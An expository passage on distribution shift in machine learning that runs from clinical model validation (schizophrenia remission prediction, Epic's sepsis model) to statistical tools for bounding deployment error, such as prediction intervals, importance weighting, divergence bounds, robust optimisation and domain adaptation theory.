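Clinical trials should make it easier for a model to transfer, because they select and treat patients according to written rules. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five international trials of schizophrenia drugs, with 217 variables per patient, to predict which of 1,513 patients would be in remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would score 0.50.

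The models averaged 0.72 on the patients they had trained on, 0.60 on held-out patients from the same trial, and 0.54 on the other trials. Only 3 of the 20 pairings of training and test trials gave results clearly better than chance. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54.

Two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 occurred within the trials and was ordinary overfitting. The remaining 0.06 came with the move to a different trial. Chekroud and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the patients differed too much, the data lacked important predictors, or outcomes depended on the setting of each trial.

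Other researchers have had more success, which suggests that the method was part of the problem. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) reports that predictions generalised after training on 384 patients with 33 informative predictors. Adding many uninformative predictors prevented this, even with 1,414 patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) describes two models, one trained on people with established schizophrenia and the other on people in a first episode of psychosis. Each model predicted remission in the group it was not trained on with a balanced accuracy of about 0.65.

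### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model to predict it, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where its AUC was 0.63. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, an article from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the research. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

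The Michigan team defined sepsis using criteria from US health agencies, while Epic used billing codes, so they did not measure quite the same thing. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers calls Epic's definition imprecise but accepts that its analysis was not wrong. Later tests also gave low scores. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected eleven results for the model, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

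Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems.

| Health system | AUC | Alarm score that catches 60% of sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
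|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The first version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. All four health systems had tuned the second version on their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well it works at a hospital that hasn't tuned it, or how much of the improvement came from tuning.

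Performance still varied after tuning. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses and more often develop sepsis after admission. The last column reflects differences in how quickly hospitals obtain blood counts, because Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

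### A range for the next hospital

Suppose a model is tested at ten hospitals, each with enough patients that chance error within a hospital is negligible. The mean AUC is 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between hospitals. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is $0.80 \pm 2.26 \times 0.04/\sqrt{10}$, or about $0.80 \pm 0.03$.

A hospital that is about to install the model needs a prediction interval, which gives a range for its own AUC. If the hospitals' AUCs follow a normal distribution, the interval for a new one, after tests at $N$ others with mean $\bar{A}$ and standard deviation $s$, is

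$$\bar{A} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}}.$$

The 1 under the root accounts for the new hospital's difference from the mean, and the $1/N$ accounts for uncertainty about the mean. The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom. It is larger when there are fewer hospitals, because $s$ is less certain. With ten hospitals it is 2.26, and the interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.89. The formula in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* uses $N-2$ degrees of freedom, which widens the interval to 0.70–0.90.

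Testing more patients at the same ten hospitals would not narrow this range, because it comes from differences between hospitals. Even testing at a thousand hospitals would narrow it only to 0.72 to 0.88. Epic based its original claim on three hospitals, and with that number the same mean and standard deviation would give a range of 0.60 to 1.00.

The number of hospitals also matters more than the number of patients at each one for estimating the mean. Suppose chance error within each hospital adds a standard deviation of 0.02. Testing four times as many patients at each of the ten hospitals would reduce the standard error of the mean only from 0.014 to 0.013. Testing the original number of patients at each of twenty hospitals would reduce it to 0.010 and require half as many patients in total as the first option.

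The eleven results for Epic's first sepsis model have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.063. The confidence interval for the mean is 0.61 to 0.69, but the prediction interval for a new hospital is 0.50 to 0.79, so the model might do no better than chance there. Even the prediction interval is probably too narrow, because the results are not independent. Nine come from one hospital network and the other two from Michigan.

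The difference in width between the confidence interval and the prediction interval can be even larger in published reviews. *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* (2026) combines 35 AUC estimates and gives a confidence interval from 0.751 to 0.832, but a prediction interval from 0.512 to 0.934. Some of the prediction interval's width reflects differences between the models reviewed as well as between sites.

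### The worst of twenty sites

Ten results are too few to check whether AUCs follow a normal distribution. A bound based on ranks assumes only that the sites are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order.

Suppose researchers test a model at 19 sites and then at a twentieth. At most one of the twenty can have a lower AUC than all the others, and each site is equally likely to be that one, so the probability that it is the twentieth is at most 5%. The lowest AUC among the first 19 is therefore a 95% lower bound on the AUC measured at the next site.

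With $N$ earlier sites, the risk is at most $1/(N+1)$, which is 25% for three sites, 9% for ten and 1% for 99. This bound does not depend on the number of patients. As with a confidence interval, the 5% for 19 sites refers to the whole procedure, so the risk is higher if those sites happen to be unusually favourable.

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) extends this reasoning to predictions for individual patients. A patient at a new hospital is not exchangeable with thousands of patients from 19 old ones, because many of the old patients share a hospital. Taking one random patient from each old hospital solves this but leaves only 19 patients. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers new sites that already have some results of their own.

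The prediction interval and the rank bound both fail when the new site is unlike the sites sampled. If Epic's three sites all scored within the range Epic reported, their scores were higher than all eleven later results. If the fourteen results were exchangeable, the chance of this would be 1 in 364. The later tests differed in at least one important way, their definition of sepsis. Similarly, the second version's AUCs of 0.90 and 0.92 at Emory and MetroHealth, which include community and safety-net hospitals, would have poorly predicted Michigan's 0.82. Where only the mix of patients differs, and the hospital knows its own mix, reweighting the earlier results can correct for the difference.

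### Testing at the site itself

A hospital can measure a model's performance on its own patients before anyone relies on it. Patel and colleagues recommend at least running the model silently, with its scores hidden from staff. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis models without testing them locally.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine US hospitals. The group trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters, then ran it silently for five and a half months on another 198,494. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training, but 0.94 and 0.85 under two other standard definitions. A hospital therefore has to choose a definition of sepsis before it can measure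 how well the model works.

A local test also lets a hospital choose the score that triggers an alarm. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, its alarms would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases.

The main difficulty for a small hospital is the wait for enough cases. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 246 patients with sepsis ($1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2/0.05^2$). All of Mass General Brigham's hospitals together see that many in about a week. The two smallest had a combined 102 during the entire silent test, so they would need more than a year. Tuning the model takes even longer, because Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters, which would take those two hospitals about 17 months combined. Small hospitals could pool their results with others, but they would have to assume that the other hospitals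 resemble their own.

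## Bounds for shifts of limited kind or size

A hospital with too few labelled cases for a local test can still estimate or bound a model's deployment error by making an assumption about how Q may differ from P. If the hospital assumes a particular kind of change, such as covariate shift, it can correct the test estimate. It can calculate a worst-case bound if it assumes a limit on the size of the change.

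### Reweighting the test cases

Take again the classifier that is wrong on 1% of day images and 11% of night images, with night scenes making up 10% of the test set but half of the images in use. Let $\ell$ be 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise. Under covariate shift, the average of $\ell$ for a given input $x$ is the same under P and Q, so

$$R_Q=\sum_x q(x)\,E[\ell\mid x]=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,E[\ell\mid x]=E_P[w(x)\,\ell],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

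The last expression is an average over P, so developers can estimate it from the test set by multiplying each image's score by its weight $w$ and averaging the results. This is called importance weighting. If only the balance of day and night changes, each night image has a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and each day image has a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. The weighted error is $0.1 \times 5 \times 0.11 + 0.9 \times 0.56 \times 0.01$, or 6%, which is the classifier's error in use.

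The estimate is less precise than an ordinary test score because a few images count for a lot. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is 3,600 for these 10,000 images. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a reason for using it: the average squared weight limits how much the weighted error can vary. It is still only a rule of thumb. Most of this classifier's mistakes are on the heavily weighted night images, so the estimate is really about as precise as a test on 2,100 random images from Q. For a guarantee, Hoeffding's inequality applies to scores between 0 and 5 instead of 0 and 1, which makes the one-sided margin five times as wide. The 95% upper bound on deployment error is then about 12%.

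When only the share of night images changes, developers can find the weights by counting. For more complicated changes, they can train a second classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs and convert its probabilities into estimates of $q(x)/p(x)$. Guarantees for such estimates need further assumptions. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the earlier work assumes that the ratio has an upper limit or is known exactly.

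Even exact weights can be useless when many features change. Maia Polo and Vicente proved in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) that, in large samples, adding features never raises the effective sample size. If five independent features each shifted as much as the day–night balance, 10,000 images would have an effective sample size of about 60 ($10{,}000 \times 0.36^5$). Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the number of features before weighting. But the corrected estimate will be biased if a discarded feature affects how often the model is wrong and also changes in distribution.

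### Weights for label shift

Under label shift, the same derivation gives each case the weight $q(y)/p(y)$, which depends only on its label. At the skin clinic from the first section, 20% of patients have the disease, compared with 5% in the test data. Diseased cases therefore get a weight of 4 and healthy cases 0.84, and the weighted error is 5%. Weights for covariate shift would be wrong here because they assume that a given mark is equally likely to be disease at the clinic and in the test data.

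The clinic may not know that 20% of its patients have the disease, but it can work this out from the classifier's outputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe the method. On the test data, the classifier flags 79% of diseased cases and 1% of healthy ones. If diseased and healthy skin look the same at the clinic, these rates still hold there. When a share $\pi$ of patients have the disease, the classifier flags a share

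$$0.79\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi).$$

If the model flags 16.6% of patients, $\pi$ must be 20%. With more than two labels, the same reasoning gives one equation for each possible output.

The method works only if every label that occurs in use also appears in the test data and the classifier responds differently to different labels. A poor classifier makes the estimate of $\pi$ unstable. If it flagged 30% of diseased cases and 20% of healthy ones, an error of 1 percentage point in the share flagged would change the estimate by 10 points.

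### Inputs that P never produces

Importance weighting fails when some inputs have zero probability under P but not under Q, because their weights would require dividing by zero and the test set contains no examples of them. Suppose 10% of images in use show snow, none of the test images do, and the classifier is wrong on 2% of the images without snow. Its deployment error could be from 1.8% to 11.8%, depending on how many snow images it gets wrong.

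With correct weights, the average weight on the test set would be about 0.9 instead of 1, which would show that a tenth of Q is missing. But many methods rescale the weights to average 1, which hides the shortfall.

### Worst-case bounds from the size of the shift

A limit on the size of a shift can bound the deployment error even when the kind of shift is unknown. Let $E$ be the set of all inputs, paired with their correct labels, that the classifier gets wrong. The probability of $E$ is 2% under P, and the deployment error is its probability under Q. The bound depends on how much the probability of $E$ can increase from P to Q within the limit.

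If no case is more than five times as likely under Q as under P, the probability of $E$ under Q is at most five times 2%, so deployment error is at most 10%.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of cases. If it is at most 0.1, deployment error is at most 2% + 10%, or 12%.

The chi-squared divergence is the average squared deviation of the density ratio $r = q/p$ from 1, $\chi^2 = E_P[(r-1)^2]$. Write $e$ for the error under P. Because $r-1$ averages zero under P,

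$$R_Q - e = E_P[(r-1)(\ell - e)] \le \sqrt{\chi^2\, e(1-e)},$$

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With $\chi^2 = 1$ and $e = 0.02$, the right-hand side is 0.14, so deployment error is at most 16%. The worst Q makes every mistake eight times as likely and everything else slightly less likely.

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same simplification works for a large family of divergences. However complicated the images are, the worst case depends only on the error rates under P and Q.

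These bounds treat the 2% as exact. Replacing it with 3.2%, the upper bound based on 10,000 test images, raises the three bounds to 16%, 13% and 21%.

The bounds are also loose for ordinary shifts. The table shows four measures of the change from 10% to 50% night images, which raises the classifier's error to 6%.

| Measure | Size of the day–night shift | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 5 | 10% |
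| Chi-squared divergence | 1.78 | 21% |
| Hellinger distance | 0.32 | 32% |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 42% |

Each bound covers every shift of the given size, including a shift toward the images the classifier gets wrong. Weber, Li and colleagues derived the bound for the Hellinger distance in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022). This distance compares the square roots of the two densities and runs from 0 to 1. The bound requires only the model's results on a sample from P, so it works for large image classifiers. They tested it on 100,000 random changes in label frequencies in CIFAR-10 and a set of Yelp reviews. The bound held but was clearly higher than the actual errors.

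### Wasserstein bounds

A new camera might make every photograph slightly brighter than any possible under P. Total variation would then be 1, its maximum, and the worst-case error would be 100%, even though the classifier's answers might hardly change.

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how similar the images are. It is the smallest average distance that cases from P must move to become cases from Q. If the loss, a numerical penalty for bad outputs, changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance a case moves, the average loss changes by at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance.

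This smoothness assumption fails for 0–1 loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 when a tiny change to an image changes the classifier's answer. Smoother losses have a finite $L$, but Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) note in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that it becomes extremely large for deep networks.

Their solution is to change each input at random before classifying it, for example by shifting its colours. The chance of a correct answer then varies smoothly with the input, even if the classifier's output does not. If the random changes are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a shift of average size $\epsilon$ lowers accuracy by at most $\mathrm{erf}(\epsilon/2\sqrt{2}\sigma)$, where erf is the error function. An average shift of $\sigma/10$ lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and one of $\sigma/2$ by at most 20.

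The guarantee applies to the randomised classifier, which may make more mistakes than the original on ordinary images. It also covers only changes to the images that don't change their labels, so a rise in the number of diseased patients would count as an infinite distance.

### The worst large subpopulation

A company may find it easier to say which groups of users matter than to choose a distance. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, calculate a model's error on the subpopulation where it performs worst, among those that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of P. Even if every user after deployment belonged to such a group, the group would be at most $1/\alpha$ times as common as in the test data, so $\alpha = 20\%$ corresponds to a density ratio of 5.

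If a subpopulation can be any set of cases, the worst 20% contains all of the classifier's mistakes and has an error rate of 2%/20%, or 10%. The bound is lower if developers name the attributes that may change. If only the mix of day and night images may change, the worst 20% consists of all the night images and an equal number of day images, and its error rate is 6%. This 6% bound holds only if the classifier's error rate within each group stays the same.

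With more attributes, developers must estimate the error for each combination, because they see only whether individual answers were right. Li, Namkoong and Xia do this with a second model and then correct for its estimation error. Combinations can matter more than single attributes. For example, in data on the blood thinner warfarin, a dosing model's error varied much more across groups defined by both age and race than age or race alone suggested.

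### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model to have the lowest possible loss under the worst Q in a chosen set:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ E_Q[\ell_\theta].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of allowed distributions. Suppose a second classifier is wrong on 4% of day images and 6% of night images. Its test error is 4.2%, more than twice the first classifier's 2%. If up to half of the images in use could be night images, its worst-case error would be 5%, compared with 6% for the first. Robust optimization would therefore select the second classifier, which would make more mistakes for users whose images are mostly from daytime.

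Limiting only the total size of the shift would not lead to this choice. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), Hu, Niu and colleagues proved that with 0–1 loss and a set defined by chi-squared or a similar divergence, the robust classifier is the same one that ordinary training would choose. This is because, in the formulas above, the worst-case error depends only on the error under P and rises with it. To get a different classifier, developers have to assume some structure in the shift, such as a change only in the balance of day and night.

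Robust training has had mixed results in practice. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested robust training and related methods on patient data. None consistently beat ordinary training, either overall or on the worst-performing group of patients, although some groups were too small for precise comparisons. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applied robust training to models that score language models' answers. Their benchmark results improved as the total variation allowed in training rose to 0.2, then worsened at larger values.

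Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived bounds that contain this trade-off. They measure excess loss, the difference between a trained model's loss under Q and the lowest loss possible there. Let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance between P and Q. With ordinary training, the bound contains the term $LW$. With robust training against all shifts of size up to $r$, this becomes

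$$L\,\max(W-r,\,0) + \Lambda_r,$$

where $\Lambda_r$ is the amount by which a shift of size $r$ could raise the loss of the best model for P. A larger $r$ reduces the first term and increases the second. Since $\Lambda_r$ can be as large as $Lr$, robust training improves the bound only if the best model for P is less sensitive to shifts than $L$ allows.

Both bounds also include the difference between the lowest possible losses under P and Q, and a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of training cases. In some earlier bounds, this error shrank much more slowly when the data had many dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving it could take 1,024 times as much data in those bounds, compared with four times in the new ones.

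The paper compares robust optimization with robust satisficing, which sets an acceptable loss and then minimises how fast the loss can rise above it as the distribution moves away from the data. Robust optimization does better when developers know the size of the shift but not its direction, while satisficing can do better when they know the direction but badly underestimate the size. The experiments cover problems such as how much stock a shop should order. The smoothness assumption excludes 0–1 error.

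### Where the limit comes from

None of these methods determines how large a shift to allow. Cauchois and colleagues call this choice a longstanding problem and describe their own way of estimating the size from existing data as heuristic.

Past shifts can help in choosing a limit on the divergence. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. By the formula above, the chi-squared divergence between the old and new images must have been at least 0.08. If 0.08 were the limit for the 2% classifier, its deployment error would be at most 6%. But 0.08 is only the smallest divergence that could explain the ImageNet drop, and future shifts may be larger.

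*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analyzed 680 psychology studies, in which researchers at 65 sites repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses. Reweighting participants by age, gender, education and similar attributes did not fully explain why results differed between sites. However, the remaining change, in how people with the same attributes responded, was often smaller than the change in the attributes themselves when both were put on a common scale. Someone who can measure the change in attributes at a new site could therefore use it to set a limit on the change in responses, which they cannot measure. Prediction intervals built this way contained the new results about as often as intended and were much narrower than worst-case intervals.

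This evidence comes from sites that were trying to run the same experiment. Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold if, for example, one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people. The evidence also concerns average effects in experiments, not the errors of trained models.

Experts can use their knowledge of a particular application to set limits on the shift. The owner of a car park may know that at most half of its camera images will be taken at night, whereas a chi-squared divergence of 1 has no intuitive meaning. For the warfarin data, Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest choosing $\alpha$ to match the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, which is 5% of the data. The bound then covers every other group of that size.

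A third option is to report the smallest shift that would break a requirement. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) argue that people can more easily say how much error they can accept than how far a distribution might move. They measure shifts by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(q/p)$ under Q. If the classifier with 2% error must stay below 5%, a divergence of 0.016 is enough to break the requirement if any part of the distribution may change. If only the balance of day and night may change, it takes 0.31. That corresponds to night images rising from 10% to 40%, and the car park's owner can judge whether such a rise is likely.

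Namkoong and colleagues compare this to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which persuaded researchers partly because a hidden factor would have to be implausibly strong to explain it away. Their measure is hard to estimate when the acceptable loss is far above the usual loss, because it then depends on rare, high-loss cases. It also doesn't cover shifts to inputs that have zero probability under P.

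### When the assumed kind of shift is wrong

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how two kinds of shift affect a guarantee for selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence score is above a threshold. Precision is the share of its answers that are right, and coverage is the share of cases it answers. A threshold is certified if enough labelled cases show, at a stated confidence level, that precision is above a target, here 90%.

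In one experiment, models sorted requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wanted. The researchers created a label shift by raising the share of requests that fitted none of the assistant's functions from about 6% in the original pool to 30%. With the old thresholds, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact frequencies restored it to 93.5%, but the models then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, they answered 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

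The researchers then simulated concept shift by leaving the requests unchanged and turning some of the models' confident correct answers into errors. Every density ratio was 1 because the inputs were the same, so reweighting had no effect. When they did this to 5% of those answers, choosing new thresholds with freshly labelled requests gave 91.3% precision at 51.7% coverage. At 10%, no threshold could be certified in any run, and the models had to abstain on every request.

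Fresh labels help only if someone notices that they are needed. When the researchers altered 2.5% of the confident correct answers, a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Until the monitor raised an alarm, the models would have kept answering under a certificate that no longer applied.

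## What unlabelled deployment data can establish

A deployed model receives a steady supply of inputs from Q, but the correct labels often arrive months later or require an expert's time. A hospital can store every scan that a model processes long before anyone confirms the diagnoses. These unlabelled inputs show how the mix of cases has changed, but any conclusion about the model's errors depends on assumptions about the missing labels.

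### A bound with one term nobody can check

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for tasks with two labels and a fixed class of models, such as all linear classifiers. For every model $h$ in the class,

$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The first term is the model's error on P, which a labelled test set estimates.

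The second term measures how much the inputs from P and Q differ in ways that affect disagreement between models in this class. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate on inputs from P and at some rate on inputs from Q. Half of $d$ is the largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of models. Checking whether two models disagree requires no labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate this term.

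The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total of error on P and error on Q that any single model in the class achieves. The proof compares $h$ with this best joint model, $h^*$:

1. Whenever $h$ is wrong on an input from Q, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree. So $R_Q(h)$ is at most $R_Q(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on Q.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on P plus $\tfrac{1}{2}d$, by the definition of $d$.
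3. When two models disagree on an input from P, at least one is wrong. Their rate of disagreement on P is therefore at most $R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$.
4. Adding these up gives the bound, since $R_P(h^*) + R_Q(h^*) = \lambda$.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of cases from P, and the disagreement rate between any two models in its class is at most 5 percentage points higher on Q than on P. If the best joint model is wrong on 1% of cases from P and 3% of cases from Q, then $\lambda$ is 4% and deployment error is at most 2% + 5% + 4% = 11%.

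Part of $\lambda$ is an error rate on Q, so checking $\lambda$ requires labels from Q. Ben-David and colleagues point out that someone with enough of those labels to estimate $\lambda$ would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere.

The measurable term also has problems. They estimated the distance by training a linear model to tell inputs from P and Q apart. This gives only a lower limit on the distance, because a better separator might exist and finding the best one is computationally intractable. They tried the method on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the new product type and $\lambda$ assumed to be negligible. When the training reviews were about books or DVDs, the distance term alone was well above 50%, the error of random guessing. Still, more distant product types led to more errors, so the distance was useful as a warning.

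The full theorem also adds a margin for sampling error. With the paper's 1,600 word features and 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each type, this margin would be about 970 percentage points. Reducing it to below 5 points would take about 420 million reviews of each type.

When $\lambda$ is large, a model can fail in use even if everything measurable looks fine. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example, adapted here to images with 1,000 levels of brightness. Every test image has an odd level and shows no animal, while every image in use has an even level and shows one. The class contains all models that report an animal when brightness is below some cut-off. A model that never reports an animal has a test error of zero. Odd and even levels alternate, so the distance term is 0.2 points. Covariate shift also holds, since no brightness level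 has one label in the test and another in use. Yet the model is wrong on every image in use. The bound still holds because $\lambda$ is 99.8%.

### When the data fit two different error rates

Collecting more unlabelled inputs does not solve the problem, even if they reveal the exact distribution of inputs under Q. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that someone who knows this distribution and all of P, labels included, can work out the deployment error of an arbitrary classifier if and only if further assumptions fix the probability of each label given each input under Q.

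To prove the "only if" part, suppose two different sets of label probabilities remain possible and fit the known data equally well. On each input where they differ, let a classifier output a label that is less likely under the first set than under the second. Its error is higher if the first set is correct, so the known data cannot determine its error.

The covariate shift and label shift assumptions each determine the label probabilities for inputs that can also occur in P, but in different ways. Garg and colleagues show that the same data can fit both assumptions, which then imply different errors.

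Their example uses two bell curves. Suppose a blood test's results are normally distributed, around 0 in healthy people and around 2 in diseased people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Half the people in the test data have the disease, and a classifier flags any result above 1.5. It flags 6.7% of the healthy and misses 30.9% of the diseased, so its test error is 18.8%. After deployment, the results follow a mixture of the same two curves, weighted 20% on the curve centred at 0 and 80% on the curve centred at 2.

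| Assumption | What stays the same | People in use with the disease | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | The spread of results within each group | 80% | 26.0% |
| Covariate shift | The chance of disease given a result | 67% | 19.3% |

No amount of unlabelled data can show which of the two rows is correct, because both predict exactly the same blood results. When the two errors differ, a method that gives the right error under one assumption gives the wrong one under the other. Garg and colleagues state that the errors differ for every classifier, but their derivation contains a sign error. With a cut-off of 1.0, halfway between the curves, both assumptions give an error of 15.9%.

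Someone with grounds for an assumption still needs enough data to use it. Images almost never repeat, so a finite sample of them is consistent with covariate shift whatever their labels are. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed grows without limit with the number of possible inputs. But most of these samples can be unlabelled inputs from Q, so unlabelled data provably help.

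Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, show how the need for labels depends on the case. They assume that at least one of several candidate features predicts the label in the same way in both settings and takes familiar values in use. Take photographs of cows and camels, with the animal's shape and the background as the candidate features:

- If some training photographs show cows on sand, the background fails to predict the label there. The labelled training data are enough to choose shape.
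- If all the training cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, both features fit. If the photographs in use then show the same animals on snow, the background takes values never seen before, which rules it out. Unlabelled photographs are enough.
- If the photographs in use show cow shapes on sand and camel shapes on grass, both features have familiar values but imply opposite labels. Only labels from Q can settle which is right, though a few would do.

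A bound based on distance would be pessimistic in all three cases, because the photographs in use look so different from the training data.

### The cost of covering every possibility

A model can allow for uncertainty by giving a set of plausible labels instead of one. The strictest version of this approach guarantees that, for each class, the set contains the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. A model can always meet this guarantee by listing every label, but such sets are useless. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies what must be given up to meet the guarantee without labels from Q.

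Suppose half the images in use are clear and half are dim. The clear ones are half dogs and half wolves, and nothing in the images distinguishes the two. The dim ones are either all dogs or all wolves, and the unlabelled images are consistent with both. Someone who knew which was true could meet the guarantee with an average of 1.3 labels per image. A rule that meets it in both cases needs at least 1.8, because it has to list both animals for most of the dim images. Han and colleagues proved that some extra labels of this kind are unavoidable when the shift is unrestricted, even for randomised rules with unlimited unlabelled data. Their result does not apply if covariate shift, label shift or another known link connects P and Q.

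With labels from Q, developers can set a separate threshold for each class. To give every class a 90% guarantee, with a 5% risk that it fails for any of them, the procedure needs at least 57 labelled cases per class when there are 10 classes and 101 when there are 1,000. For a class with fewer labels, the guarantee holds only when every answer includes that class. If a class makes up 1% of cases, developers would need to label about 5,700 random cases to find 57 examples of it.

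### Certifying a model or refusing to

Instead of always producing a number, an algorithm can refuse when the shift looks dangerous. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define such an algorithm. It receives labelled cases from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and either rejects or accepts and returns a classifier. It must have two properties, each with a chosen probability such as 95%:

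- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error on Q is at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.
- Completeness: if the inputs in use have the same distribution as in P, it accepts.

Soundness has to hold for any distribution of deployment inputs. Completeness rules out an algorithm that always rejects, but still allows rejection after a harmless change.

Suppose a disease is present exactly when a blood result exceeds an unknown cut-off that is the same everywhere. Among 1,000 labelled cases, the highest healthy result is 4.9 and the lowest diseased result is 5.1. A classifier with a cut-off of 5.0 can be wrong only between those two values. If 1% of a large unlabelled sample from Q falls in this range, deployment error is at most about 1%, however much the other results have changed. If 30% of the sample falls in the range, the algorithm rejects. Under P, only about 0.2% of results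 would fall in the range on average, so the algorithm would rarely reject when nothing had changed.

With many features, the region where the labelled data leave the answer open can be hard to shrink. For general linear classifiers, this approach can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. Klivans and colleagues therefore also use moment matching:

1. Estimate the moments of the inputs in use up to some degree $k$. These are the averages of each feature, of each product of two features, and so on up to products of $k$.
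2. Reject if any of them is far from the corresponding moment under P.
3. Otherwise, accept, fit the best polynomial of degree $k$ to the labelled cases, and classify by whether its value is positive or negative.

This works when one polynomial is never above the true rule, another is never below it, and the two are close on average under P. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If P and Q have matching moments, the two polynomials are also close on average under Q, and the true rule still lies between them.

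The number of moments grows quickly, reaching about 4.6 million for 100 features and products of up to four. The guarantees cover linear classifiers, small decision trees and a few other simple classes, and mostly require the inputs in P to be normally distributed or random bits. For some other classes, Klivans and colleagues proved that any such algorithm takes time exponential in the number of features, although faster algorithms exist when P and Q are the same.

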